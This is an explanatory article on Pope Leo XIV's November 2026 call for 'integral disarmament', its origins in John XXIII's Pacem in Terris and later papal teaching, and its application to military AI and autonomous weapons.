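# Pope Leo XIV's call for "integral disarmament" and its bearing on AI weapons

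## What did Pope Leo XIV say on 26 November 2026?

Leo XIV, pope since May 2025, called for integral disarmament on 26 November 2026 in a short address at the Vatican about dialogue between religions. Integral disarmament is a Catholic term for disarmament that reaches people's fears, attitudes and words as well as their weapons. Its papal use goes back to John XXIII, who was pope from 1958 to 1963. Leo said that technical progress is drawing artificial intelligence (AI) into war and leaving more and more life-and-death decisions to machines. In his view, treaties and smaller arsenals cannot meet that danger on their own, because people's hearts and minds also have to change.

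Leo heads the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. The Holy See is distinct from Vatican City, the small state where it sits, and is itself a subject of international law that exchanges ambassadors, signs treaties and takes part in arms talks. Its departments, called dicasteries, are similar to ministries. Leo's visitors that day came from the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue, which Paul VI founded under another name in 1964. It handles relations with most other religions, though a different office handles relations with Judaism. *Papa Leão XIV alerta* (Adibuah, 2026) reports that the dicastery's work in 2026 included a first conference of Christians and Confucians, in South Korea in August, and a visit to the United Kingdom in October by its prefect, Cardinal George Jacob Koovakad.

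### The assembly and its theme

The dicastery held its 15th plenary assembly in Rome from 24 to 26 November, which closed with the papal audience in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace. The Spanish-language Catholic site InfoVaticana set out the programme beforehand in *El Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso celebra del 24 al 26* (2026). Koovakad presided. The dicastery had summoned its members and consultors (outside advisers), and its one guest from another Christian body was Angeliki Ziaka, representing the World Council of Churches. Church officials and experts were therefore meeting to discuss other religions, not to meet those religions' leaders.

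Their theme was what interreligious dialogue can contribute to education for an "unarmed and disarming" peace. The phrase is Leo's own, and he had already made it the theme of the World Day of Peace for 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference to present the Message for the World Day of Peace*, 2025). The Church keeps that day every 1 January, and the pope writes a message for it. When it announced the theme, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development (2025) explained that an unarmed peace does not rest on fear, threats or weapons, and that a disarming peace can settle conflicts, open hearts and create trust, so that others come to lay down their weapons too.

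The assembly approached the theme from five angles: geopolitics, the theology of peace, AI and human relations, education and reconciliation, and prayer. The model for the prayer strand was Assisi, the Italian town where John Paul II gathered religious leaders to pray for peace in 1986. AI was therefore on the agenda before Leo spoke, but InfoVaticana's description of the AI strand refers to human relations and the dignity of the person, not weapons.

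The press disagreed on how often such assemblies meet. The Catholic Herald's *Authentic interreligious dialogue does not compromise the Gospel, says Pope* (2026) calls this one annual, while Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo* cites a 2022 rule that asks dicasteries to convene their members every two years. The actual gap may have been longer. Exaudi's *Church of mutual listening in which everyone has something to learn* (2022) shows that Pope Francis received an earlier plenary in June 2022, and the dicastery's secretary planned to review four years of activity for the members in November 2026.

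### How much weight an address carries

An encyclical is a papal letter of high teaching authority, cited by paragraph number. Leo devoted one, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. An address to visitors carries much less authority. Popes give several in an ordinary week, and these addresses mostly apply or repeat existing teaching.

The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, listed three things in its constitution *Lumen gentium* that help Catholics judge how firmly a pope means what he says. These are the kind of document, how often he repeats the teaching, and his manner of speaking. The November address is a modest kind of document, but repetition gives it more weight, since Leo had made most of the same points about AI and disarmament in his peace message nearly a year before. His remark that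 machines take over more and more decisions is different, because it is a factual claim whose truth depends on what armed forces do.

### The speech in order

The Vatican posted the text in Italian and English. In the Italian version, *Partecipanti alla Plenaria del Dicastero per il Dialogo Interreligioso* (2026), Leo begins by calling the theme timely because conflict, mistrust and division are straining the bonds of the human family.

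Leo then turns to doctrine, saying that God wants all people to be saved and that this plan finds its fullness in Jesus. The Church can still recognise "seeds of the Word" in other traditions, he says, and rejects nothing in them that is true and holy; both phrases come from documents of the Second Vatican Council. He holds that dialogue, properly understood, is part of the Church's mission of leading others to Christ, so it neither compromises the Gospel nor weakens that mission. A Buddhist or Muslim reader might find this an odd basis for a shared effort at peace. Leo does not address this concern, beyond saying that dialogue bears witness to "a harmony founded on truth".

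He then turns to world politics. He says peoples are more and more connected, yet fear, rivalry and exclusion keep pushing them apart. He lists armed conflicts, fading trust in cooperation among states, and the manipulation of religion for political ends, and says many people want concord but feel powerless. In response, he quotes an appeal to meet, talk and negotiate from *Magnifica Humanitas* 222, then a line from paragraph 223 on the message of peace at the centre of the great spiritual paths. Both quotations come from the encyclical's passage on reviving dialogue. He does not cite the encyclical in the next paragraph, which is on AI, even though the encyclical is itself about AI.

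After that paragraph the speech is about education. Leo says that concord is a gift of God, but that people must also cultivate it by forming consciences, until it becomes an inner disposition and a way of treating others. He adds that fear and prejudice spread easily in digital environments, and he wants young people to learn to communicate responsibly. According to InfoVaticana's *León XIV pide al Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso un diálogo* (2026), he closes by saying that education for peace will last only if the whole Church shares the work. He considers dialogue too important to leave to specialists, and says it needs room in families, parishes, schools and workplaces, as part of daily life and not merely as a tactic. He wants each local Church to patiently sow trust, mutual understanding and fraternity in its own circumstances.

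### The paragraph on AI

The paragraph has five sentences and about 130 words in Italian. The term "artificial intelligence" occurs only in the first of them.

In that first sentence, Leo says peace is also at risk from advances that "promote the militarization of artificial intelligence", in the English wording Catholic Culture quotes, while people increasingly entrust life-and-death decisions to machines. He names no army, company, war or weapon, and gives no figures. He refers to his World Day of Peace message for this point.

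Two kinds of technology could fit his description. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, an operator might send a drone towards an area, where it picks out a vehicle with its own sensors and dives on it. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who formally decides. It might search intercepted calls and aerial video and return a list of buildings to strike, which an officer then approves or rejects.

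With autonomous weapons, the machine makes the final choice. Targeting software is harder to classify because a person approves every strike, but that approval is nominal if the person has only a few seconds and no way to check the target list. It then matters whether there is human control, meaning a person's real ability to understand, judge and stop a use of force. Some definitions include this idea. For example, the *IC Thematic Dialogue summaries* (2026) from Religions for Peace, an interfaith network, describe lethal autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Leo does not distinguish between the two technologies. His wording could cover both, but the speech does not make clear whether he meant it to include targeting software.

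In the second sentence, Leo says that these challenges to concord, together with others that arise from technological progress, invite us to rediscover the meaning of "integral disarmament", which political agreements or a mere reduction of weapons cannot bring about alone. The word "rediscover" implies that the idea is an old one. Leo does not dismiss arms control as useless, since "alone" (*solo* in the Italian) means only that treaties and weapons reductions are not enough.

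He goes on to say that facing them requires a profound transformation of hearts and minds. In the Italian, "them" refers to the challenges. So Leo is saying that people cannot meet the challenge of militarized AI without an inner change, as well as making that change part of integral disarmament.

He supports this by paraphrasing paragraph 113 of John XXIII's encyclical *Pacem in Terris* (1963): unless disarmament is so complete that it reaches people's souls, nobody will be able to stop the arms race. This makes inner change a necessary condition for ending the arms race as a whole, which is a much larger goal than outlawing one class of weapon. States might ban a particular weapon while still fearing one another. Leo does not discuss that possibility in the address, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that he thinks a treaty on autonomous weapons must wait for a conversion of hearts.

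In the last sentence, Leo says that religions have an essential role, part of which concerns "the growing temptation to weaponize even thoughts and words", in the official English quoted in Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In the English, religions guard against this temptation, while in the Italian (*mettere in guardia*) they warn others of it. In both versions, Leo makes the remark about language while describing the task of religions. He does not say that AI turns words into weapons, although someone who reads only the first and last sentences could easily connect the two. He again refers to the World Day of Peace message, which most of his paragraph restates.

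### What he asked of governments

Leo made no concrete policy proposal in the paragraph on AI, such as a treaty, a ban, a moratorium or a rule on human control. He also did not mention the arms talks that states had scheduled in Geneva that month. His appeal to negotiate, one paragraph earlier, was general. InfoVaticana reports no demands on states in the closing part, only requests to Catholics and their local Churches.

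Four weeks earlier, on 30 October, he had been far more specific at an AI conference in the Vatican, as Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* reported. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes him encouraging the states due to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". He also wanted decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force to stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", and he asked for shared standards, independent supervision and remedies for people whom AI harms. The demand for oversight is broader than the ban because it would also apply to targeting software.

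Leo also spoke of disarming AI in the October address, but of disarming people in the November one. The phrase "disarming AI" comes from *Magnifica Humanitas* 110, where it means freeing the technology from military, commercial and cognitive competition for dominance. The change probably owes more to the audience than to a change of mind, because the dicastery he addressed in November deals with other religions, has no say over weapons law, and had met to discuss education. He had also continued to speak about arms between the two addresses. On 25 November, Ibrahim (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV urges end to arms race*, reported for the Syrian state news agency that the pope had called on world powers to end the arms race and had warned of the dangers of digital warfare.

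### How the press reported it

Several Catholic outlets treated the address mainly as a statement about mission. The Catholic Herald wrote in its headline that authentic dialogue does not compromise the Gospel. Catholic Culture led with dialogue as an expression of evangelization and quoted the sentences on AI further down. InfoVaticana also led with the Gospel and mission, and mentioned the militarization of AI in the subheading. This emphasis is fair, since doctrine comes first in the speech and takes up more room than AI.

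Ishmael Adibuah's report for the Catholic news service EWTN News instead emphasized dialogue as a way to disarm hearts and nations, and mentioned AI only in passing. Catholic World Report ran it under a headline about hearts and nations. The Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo ran it in Portuguese under a headline in which the pope warns that even thoughts are being turned into weapons. That headline presented this as already happening, whereas Leo had spoken of a growing temptation to do it.

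These first reports include almost no reactions, and neither Adibuah nor InfoVaticana quotes a reply from a government, an arms manufacturer, an AI company or a leader of another religion.

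## Where does the phrase "integral disarmament" come from?

The phrase comes from *disarmo integrale* in the Italian text of *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), the encyclical that John XXIII published on 11 April 1963. Neither the official Latin text nor the English translation that Leo XIV quotes contains such a phrase, so an English reader who looks up paragraph 113 will not find the words that Leo credits to John.

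### An encyclical after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two powers were close to nuclear war. John XXIII appealed for peace over the radio on 25 October. That winter Pietro Pavan, a priest who specialised in Catholic social teaching, drafted an encyclical on peace for him, *Pacem in terris*. According to La Civiltà Cattolica's *Il cinquantesimo anniversario della Pacem in terris*, the early draft already covered disarmament and atomic war at length. It also included the idea that in the atomic age it is almost impossible to think of war as an instrument of justice, which remains in paragraph 127 of the published encyclical.

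John was by then gravely ill. L'Osservatore Romano's *Peace is more than the absence of war* (2023) quotes his journal for 7 January 1963, in which he writes that he read all 111 typed pages alone and found them "very well thought out and well done". He hoped to publish the encyclical at Easter. He signed it in front of television cameras on 9 April, released it two days later, on Holy Thursday, and died that June. It was the first encyclical addressed to "all men of good will" as well as to Catholics.

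Pavan may therefore have written the words *disarmo integrale*. This makes little difference to their authority, because an encyclical counts as the teaching of the pope who signs it.

### The argument of paragraphs 109 to 119

John XXIII's *Pacem in Terris* (1963) discusses disarmament in its part on relations between states. John begins with the cost, saying in paragraph 109 that the richer countries have built enormous stocks of weapons, which burdens their own people while poorer countries go without the help they need to develop.

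In paragraph 110 he addresses the usual justification, that peace depends on an equal balance of armaments. When governments believe this, he writes, if one country strengthens its forces, others feel they must catch up, and once one has atomic weapons, the rest feel entitled to weapons of equal destructive force.

So people live in constant fear (paragraph 111), and John thinks the fear is reasonable. He finds it hard to believe anyone would deliberately start such a war, and he grants that the weapons act as a deterrent. But he warns that a chance event could still start one, and that nuclear tests alone might endanger life on earth.

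In paragraph 112, he makes demands that a diplomat could also have made. Governments should stop the arms race, reduce their stockpiles simultaneously, ban nuclear weapons, and agree on a disarmament programme with an effective system of mutual control.

The argument becomes distinctively religious in paragraph 113. John says it is impossible to stop the arms race, reduce armaments or finally abolish them unless disarmament is thorough and reaches "men's very souls". Everyone, he says, has to help drive fear and the anxious expectation of war out of people's minds. This requires the world to base peace on mutual trust instead of an equal supply of weapons, because only trust can make peace last.

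John wants individual souls to change, but the principle he wants to replace is one that governments follow in dealing with each other. He seems to reason that fear makes each government match its neighbour's weapons, so a treaty that removes the weapons but not the fear leaves a motive to rebuild them. He does not cite cases to show that arms control fails without trust.

He does argue that the goal can be achieved. In paragraphs 114 to 116 he gives three motives for pursuing it: reason requires states to settle their relations without armed force, everybody longs to be rid of the threat of war, and everybody would benefit. In paragraph 117 he begs rulers to spare no effort. In paragraph 118 he asks them to look for a point of agreement from which to start "treaties which are sincere, lasting, and beneficial", and in paragraph 119 he promises his prayers.

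John places his demand for inner disarmament between a list of arms-control measures and a request for treaties, and that order matters for how one reads Leo. John never tells governments to wait for a change of heart before they negotiate. In paragraph 118, he says they should bring mutual trust to the negotiations.

### Paragraph 113 in four languages

The wording of the central sentence differs more than one would expect in an official document.

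| Language | Key words | Literal sense | Otherwise, disarmament is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | *plenus expletusque sit atque ipsos attingat animos* | full and complete, and reaching minds themselves | impossible |
| Italian | *disarmo integrale; se cioè non si smontano anche gli spiriti* | integral disarmament, that is, one that dismantles people's spirits too | impossible or almost |
| French | *un désarmement intégral qui atteigne aussi les âmes* | an integral disarmament that also reaches souls | unachievable or almost |
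| English | "thoroughgoing and complete, and reach men's very souls" | as it stands | impossible |

The phrase appears in the Italian and French texts. The Italian text introduces a definition with *cioè* ("that is"), explaining that disarmament is integral if it also takes apart the spirit of war in people. The verb is *smontare*, which Italians use for dismantling a machine or a piece of furniture. The text adds that people have to dissolve the *psicosi bellica*, or war psychosis.

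John XXIII's official Latin is less vivid than the Italian. Classical Latin has no noun for disarmament, so the translators wrote *ab armis discessus*, a departure from arms. The inner change is what "integral" means in the Italian, but it looks like a further requirement in the Latin, where the departure has to be complete and also has to reach people's minds. The Latin also replaces "war psychosis" with fear and anxious expectation of war, and the English follows it almost word for word in that phrase.

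The versions in the last column of the table differ in substance. In Italian and in John XXIII's French text, disarmament without inner change is impossible "or almost" so. The Latin and the English omit this qualification. Only the milder version allows that an agreement between governments that still distrust one another might occasionally succeed. In November 2026 Leo XIV took the phrase from the Italian tradition but followed the stricter version. His Italian paraphrase has *non sarà possibile* ("it will not be possible"), without an "almost".

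The phrase *disarmo integrale* was probably not added to the Italian text later. The diocese of Turin printed the encyclical in its review in April 1963, and the phrase is already there.

In 1963 the National Catholic Welfare Conference, the organisation of the American bishops, published an English edition of John XXIII's *Pacem in Terris* based on a translation from the Vatican's own press. According to a note at the front, the editors made many changes, "some of them important", once they had received the official Latin. English versions were therefore circulating before the editors had the Latin. This history may be why "integral" never became established in English, though the note does not mention paragraph 113.

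Paragraph numbers also cause confusion because they differ between editions. The official Latin text and the Turin printing have none. The English and French texts on the Vatican's website number the paragraph 113, but one Italian edition of *Pacem in Terris* has the same words in number 61. Leo's Italian address cites 113, so anyone checking it against that edition will look in the wrong place. *Not strength, but trust*, an English article from the Italian Catholic peace community Sermig, cites number 60 for the demands that English editions place in 112, and translates *disarmo integrale* as "complete disarmament".

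That is a fair translation. *Integrale* is an everyday Italian word: *pane integrale* is wholemeal bread, and an *edizione integrale* is an unabridged edition. An Italian reader in 1963 would first have understood "total disarmament", then learned from the rest of the sentence that John included people's spirits in the total. In English, "integral" sounds like a technical term, and it has become one over the years.

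### Was John the first?

In *Peace be with you all*, his message for the World Day of Peace 2026, Leo XIV (2025) writes that John "was the first pope to advocate 'integral disarmament,'" and that only a renewal of heart and mind can achieve it. He then quotes paragraph 113 of John's encyclical in English. He changes "men's very souls" to "people's very souls" and "men's minds" to "our minds", but keeps "thoroughgoing and complete", so the quotation supports the idea without containing the phrase. The Italian and French versions of the encyclical do contain its equivalent.

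Pope Francis attributed the phrase to John XXIII before Leo did. In April 2023, for the encyclical's sixtieth anniversary, Francis wrote that the world needs what John "called 'integral disarmament'", according to Catholic News Service's *On 60th anniversary of 'Pacem in Terris,' pope calls for disarmament*. He added that peace through a balance of weapons must give way to "the principle that true peace can only be built in mutual trust". That wording is close to a literal translation of the Italian paragraph, so he or his staff were probably working from it. Cardinal Michael Czerny repeated the credit when he presented Leo's message to the press, referring to the integral disarmament "first proposed by Pope John XXIII" (Czerny, 2025, *Presentation of the Message for the World Day of Peace 2026*).

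John certainly used the phrase, but it is harder to establish that no earlier pope did, because that would mean checking everything his predecessors wrote and said. The passage provides some evidence that he was the first. In it, John quotes Pius XII twice, both times on the ruin that war brings, but cites no earlier pope for the idea of disarming people inwardly.

### The diplomats' formula

Governments already had their own phrase, "general and complete disarmament." The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed such disarmament at the United Nations in September 1959, and that November the General Assembly unanimously adopted it as a goal, under effective international control. "General" meant that every state would take part, and "complete" meant that states would keep only the forces and weapons they needed for order at home and for a United Nations peace force.

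In September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament. States would disband their armies, close bases and destroy their stockpiles in stages. Inspectors would check each stage, and the measures had to be balanced throughout so that no state gained a military advantage. The phrase reappears in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

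John's demands in paragraph 112 are close to this programme. He too wants simultaneous reductions, a ban on nuclear weapons and effective controls, and the Latin *plenus expletusque* would have reminded a reader of the diplomats' word "complete". However, he does not quote their formula in the passage. McCloy and Zorin considered disarmament complete once the armies and arsenals were gone, but John also required the removal of the fear that made people want them.

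The two approaches also treat the balance of forces differently. The negotiators of 1961 assumed that states would disarm only if none fell behind, so they built balance into each step. John wants governments to stop treating balance as the basis of peace. Yet he asks for reductions "all round and simultaneously", which suggests that he accepts balance as a method for reducing weapons but not as the foundation of the peace that would follow. He does not explain how governments should move from balanced reductions to a peace that no longer depends on balance.

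### From Paul VI to Francis

John's successor, Paul VI, sent a message to the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament on 24 May 1978. In the French text, *Message du Pape Paul VI à la session extraordinaire des Nations Unies* (Paul VI, 1978), he adopts the secular goal of *désarmement général et complet*. He does not use the phrase *désarmement intégral*, but he keeps John's idea in a play on two similar French words, writing that there will be no disarmament of weapons (*armes*) without a disarmament of souls (*âmes*).

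Paul VI also addresses a difficulty that John had passed over quickly. He says trust between governments can collapse because the international situation depends on human wills that are "tragically free". Solid trust therefore needs institutions that can protect each state's security and rights by peaceful means, giving states the protection they now seek from their own weapons. He calls this replacing the "balance of terror" with a "balance of trust". Better relations between the great powers would help disarmament, and controlled disarmament would in turn improve relations. Inner and outer disarmament therefore advance together in his account, which makes it more practical than John's "unless".

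In the message, Paul VI describes the political realists' view that "an unarmed peace" (*une paix désarmée*) is always exposed to danger and that its weakness invites attack. He argues that security through balance cannot go on indefinitely without catastrophe. Almost half a century later, Leo made "unarmed" peace his ideal.

John Paul II titled his 1984 World Day of Peace message "From a new heart, peace is born". The idea is recognisably that of paragraph 113, but the title refers to the heart rather than to disarmament.

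Under Benedict XVI, the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, the Holy See's office for social questions, used the phrase in the theme of a seminar it held in Rome on 11 and 12 April 2008. *Letter of His Holiness Benedict XVI to Cardinal Renato Raffaele Martino* (Benedict XVI, 2008), addressed to the council's president, greets the participants and gives the full theme as "Disarmament, Development and Peace. Prospects for Integral Disarmament".

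English-language reports translated the phrase differently. AsiaNews' *"Holistic disarmament" at a meeting of Justice and Peace* (2008) used "holistic" and traced the idea to *Pacem in Terris*, explaining that disarmament concerns the human heart even before it concerns weapons. Catholic News Agency (2008) used "comprehensive" and reported Martino as saying that every person can be an architect of disarmament "if he has the courage to disarm his own heart". Vatican Radio's *Pope Calls for People to Disarm their Hearts* (2008) reported that Benedict made the same appeal while reaffirming each state's right to defend itself.

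The phrase returned in November 2017, when the Vatican held a symposium called "Perspectives for a World Free from Nuclear Weapons and for Integral Disarmament". That July, states had adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and the Holy See had already ratified it. At the symposium, Francis said John had pointed to integral disarmament as the goal, then quoted the familiar English sentence with "thoroughgoing and complete". Leo's peace message of 2025 pairs the same phrase with the same quotation. The "and" in the symposium's title distinguishes the two goals. A world without nuclear weapons could still be far from integral disarmament, because conventional weapons and the hostility behind them would remain.

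### Does it echo "integral human development"?

Catholics who hear "integral" today are likely to think of integral human development, the idea that development should benefit every person and the whole of each person, including their spiritual life. One of the Holy See's departments is named after it. Paul VI made the idea prominent in his 1967 encyclical *Populorum Progressio*, four years after *Pacem in Terris*, so John XXIII cannot have taken his phrase from Paul's encyclical.

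The adjective "integral" was already in use. The 1963 Turin printing uses *sviluppo integrale* (integral development) in a passage that defines the common good as the social conditions that help people develop fully as persons. John took that definition from his 1961 encyclical, *Mater et Magistra*. Just before the definition, he says that the common good concerns the whole human being, including the needs of both body and spirit. Integral disarmament follows the same pattern, with weapons corresponding to the body and people's fears to the spirit. John does not connect the two phrases, and because *integrale* is an ordinary word, the resemblance may be partly a matter of habit. Most likely, both phrases grew out of the same Catholic way of speaking about the whole person, and neither was modelled on the other.

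Later popes did connect them. Paul VI told the United Nations in 1978 that disarmament, a new world order and development were inseparable, and asked states to spend part of what they saved on arms on poorer countries. John's complaint in paragraph 109 had implied a similar link. The 2008 seminar put disarmament and development side by side in its title, and FamVin's *Pope calls for "new humanism" and integral disarmament* (2008) quotes Benedict on the need for "an integral and solidary humanism" in which disarmament takes on an ethical and spiritual dimension. The council that organised the seminar merged into the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development in 2016, according to the dicastery's page for the proceedings, *Prospects for Integral Disarmament*. The dicastery then prepared the 2017 symposium. Whatever Pavan and John had in mind, by then a Vatican official could hardly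 use one phrase without thinking of the other.

### From nuclear arsenals to artificial intelligence

John was concerned mainly with nuclear weapons. Paul VI also put them first, but he added chemical, radiological and other indiscriminate weapons, as well as the trade in conventional arms, which he called the main fuel of local wars. He also gave technology a larger role. He argued that the search for balance makes each side want a margin of superiority, and that this, together with rapid scientific progress, produces ever more sophisticated weapons in an "almost autonomous" process. He was describing the arms race, not machines that choose targets, but his description would also fit a competition in military AI.

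Leo's peace message of December 2025 discusses both military AI and integral disarmament but does not connect them. He discusses AI in the part on unarmed peace, where he says that its military use has made armed conflict more tragic and that political and military leaders increasingly shirk responsibility by "delegating" decisions about life and death to machines. Integral disarmament appears in the next part, on disarming peace, just before the warning about thoughts and words. Passages on Francis of Assisi, the birth of Jesus and human fragility separate the two.

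*Magnifica Humanitas* then made "disarming AI" a distinct theme in May 2026. In July, the Arms Control Association published *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), subtitled "Disarming AI and Building a Just Peace". In his address of 26 November, Leo mentioned "integral disarmament" and AI in consecutive sentences, a connection he had not made in his peace message.

Pope Leo's call for integral disarmament now covers AI as well as nuclear weapons. In July 2026, he argued in the foreword to a book that true peace comes through disarmament, not nuclear deterrence, as The Catholic Herald reports in *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book*.

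The phrase fits rivalry over AI weapons better than it fits leaders' use of machines to avoid responsibility. In paragraph 113, John describes governments arming because they fear each other. If armies adopt AI because they expect their enemies to do so, his reasoning applies with hardly any change. But Leo also objects to leaders who escape responsibility for decisions about killing by handing them to machines. A government could do that without any rival to fear, for instance to save money or to spare its officers a hard choice, and more trust between states would not stop it. John had no reason to consider that problem in 1963, and Leo does not explain in his short address how integral disarmament would solve it.

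## What does it mean to disarm hearts, minds and words?

For Leo XIV, disarming hearts and minds means freeing people from the fear that makes them treat others as enemies, and also waking their conscience. Conscience matters for leaders who hand decisions about killing to machines. An official who feels answerable for the deaths might refuse to shift responsibility to software, though Leo does not spell this out. In his message for the World Day of Peace 2026, he denounces the private economic and financial interests that push states towards military AI, but says that denouncing them would not be enough "unless we also awakened conscience and critical thought". Leo's model of an awakened conscience is Francis of Assisi, who gave up the desire for power over others when Italian cities were at war.

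### The argument of the peace message

The message opens with "Peace be with you", the risen Jesus's greeting to his disciples. Leo calls peace "a presence and a journey" as well as a goal, so he thinks people can have it before wars end. He quotes Augustine, the North African bishop (354–430) who inspired Leo's religious order, telling Christians that they must have peace themselves if they want to draw others to it.

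He then argues that fear now passes for realism. Many people, he writes, call stories about the world "realistic" when they leave out hope and the beauty of others. Once people treat peace as a distant ideal, they are no longer scandalized when someone denies it to others or even wages war in its name. Eventually they see it as a fault not to be prepared enough for war. Leaders can then present higher military spending as a justified response to threats, and schools and media teach that security comes only from arms. Leo would rather they kept alive the memory of the twentieth century's millions of victims.

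He supports this with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's finding that world military spending rose by 9.4% in 2024, to $2,718 billion. This is evidence that states are arming, but not that fear has distorted anyone's judgement. A government that has seen an army invade its neighbour may have good reason to buy weapons.

The Italian theologian Vito Mancuso raises a similar objection in *Perchè serve anche la forza per salvare la pace* ("Why force is also needed to save peace", 2026). He calls "unarmed and disarming" a beautiful expression but finds the thesis unconvincing. He argues that ethics needs both values and a realistic analysis of the situation, and that values alone give only utopian idealism. Leo would reply that his critics' own analysis is incomplete because it leaves out the people who have not forgotten peace even where only rubble remains. Mancuso could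 accept that such people exist and still ask what they can do against an army.

In the message, Leo calls peace unarmed because Jesus was. When his disciples tried to defend him by force, Jesus told Peter to put away his sword, and Leo says this nonviolent response troubled them. Leo calls Jesus's way an "unarmed struggle" in real political circumstances, so he does not mean passivity. He also reminds Christians that they have too often been complicit in violence.

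Leo explains the second adjective by saying that "goodness is disarming", and he suggests that this may be why God became a child. The thought of children and of others who are equally fragile "cuts to the heart", and he believes nothing else can change people as much. But fragility can disarm only an adversary who notices it and can be moved by it. A soldier at a checkpoint might be moved, but a drone that picks its target by sensor can't be, and an officer who sees only a list of buildings has little chance to be.

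Leo adds that none of this should "detract from the importance of the political dimension". He repeats John XXIII's request for sincere and lasting treaties and calls diplomacy, mediation and international law a "disarming path". He also wants stronger supranational institutions, nonviolent participation in public life, and restorative justice, in which offenders and the people they harmed meet to face what happened. He calls for both inner change and political action, though he is less clear about which should come first when a government is willing to negotiate but still afraid.

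### Fear and the lust for domination

Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, gave his own interpretation of the message when he presented it to the press. He called fear "the fundamental hindrance to disarmament", but also said the human heart is aggressive as well as peace-loving. He connected the heart's wish for power over others, and the temptation to weaponize thoughts and words, with what Augustine called *libido dominandi*, the lust for domination. In *The City of God*, Augustine wrote that this lust rules the state that sets out to rule other nations.

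Czerny treats fear and the desire to dominate as parts of one problem, but they call for different responses. Reassurance can help a government that arms out of fear, whereas one that wants to dominate may take it as an opening. Paragraph 113 of *Pacem in Terris* deals almost entirely with fear, so Czerny's use of Augustine makes the idea of disarming hearts darker and probably more realistic. It also makes the task harder, because people usually know when they are afraid but rarely admit that they want to dominate.

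Czerny says everyone, not only political and economic leaders, has to deal with their own "inner, small-scale belligerence". He then quotes Augustine's remark that anyone who can think about the horrors of war without anguish has lost all human feeling. Czerny's footnote cites Book XIV of *The City of God*, but the words come from Book XIX, where Augustine discusses just wars. Augustine allows that injustice may force a wise person to fight, but insists that such a person should grieve over it.

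Maria Agnese Moro spoke at the same presentation. The Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group, murdered her father, the former prime minister Aldo Moro, in 1978, and she has since taken part in restorative justice meetings with former members of armed groups. In *Presentazione del Messaggio per la Giornata Mondiale della Pace 2026*, Moro says that peace never comes from silent weapons alone. She says people also have to defuse the mental and emotional mechanisms behind violence, and deal with the "radioactive waste" it leaves in those who commit it and those who suffer it. For her, dehumanization is what has to be undone. By that account, a disarmed mind would be one that has gone back to seeing an enemy as a person, which is a more concrete description than any in the message.

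### Where "unarmed and disarming" comes from

Within minutes of first appearing as pope, on 8 May 2025, Leo wished his hearers the peace of the risen Christ. The official English translation of his *First "Urbi et Orbi" Blessing of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2025) describes this peace as "unarmed and disarming, humble and persevering". The Italian word translated as "unarmed" is *disarmata*, which can also mean "disarmed" and so suggests someone who once had weapons and gave them up.

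The most likely source is a prayer by Christian de Chergé, prior of the Trappist monastery of Tibhirine in Algeria, who had asked himself how to pray for the armed men who forced their way into the monastery. He died in 1996 after being kidnapped with six other monks, and the Church beatified him with 18 other martyrs of Algeria in 2018. The day after Leo's election on 8 May, AsiaNews (2025) noted that he had been elected on the martyrs' feast day, quoted the prayer as "Lord, disarm them. And disarm us", and called the connection likely.

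Better evidence began to appear in August 2025, when the Vatican's publishing house announced a collection of Leo's speeches and linked the phrase to de Chergé, according to The Record's *Pope's first World Peace Day message draws from his first public greeting*. Aleteia (2025) then reported that Leo had quoted the prayer in a book preface. In the version he used, de Chergé asks whether he has the right to pray "disarm him" unless he begins with "disarm me". The preface shows that Leo knows and values the prayer, though it doesn't prove that he was thinking of Tibhirine on the balcony.

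The order of the prayer explains much about how Leo uses the phrase. De Chergé still wants the gunman to lose his weapon, but he starts with himself because he can do something about his own hatred. A longer extract in Aleteia (2026) shows that the preface then turns to Augustine, who lived in what is now Algeria some 1,600 years earlier.

### Disarming words

Four days after his election, Leo told journalists, "Let us disarm words and we will help to disarm the world." In his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to Representatives of the Media* (2025), he asked for communication that does not use aggressive words or seek agreement no matter what, and that never separates the search for truth from love. Peace begins, he said, in how people look at others, listen to them and speak about them. He also said that AI's "immense potential" requires responsibility and discernment, and that everyone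 shares this responsibility according to their age and role.

Pro Oriente, an Austrian foundation for dialogue between the churches, calls the line about disarming words Leo's signature motto. Much of the idea came from Pope Francis. In the speech, Leo credited him with the invitation to disarm communication of prejudice, resentment, fanaticism and hatred. The motto also resembles a line in a letter Francis wrote from hospital to the newspaper Corriere della Sera in March 2025, in which he said people must disarm words to disarm minds and the Earth. Leo cites a different passage of that letter in his peace message. Francis's version includes a middle step that Leo's motto leaves out, in which hostile words influence people's minds and those people then fight or support those who do.

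On 16 May 2025 Leo told the ambassadors to the Holy See that people build peace in the heart by rooting out pride and choosing their words carefully, because words can wound and even kill. Opus Dei's *10 frasi di papa Leone XIV sulla pace* (2025) lists this passage among ten of his sayings on peace.

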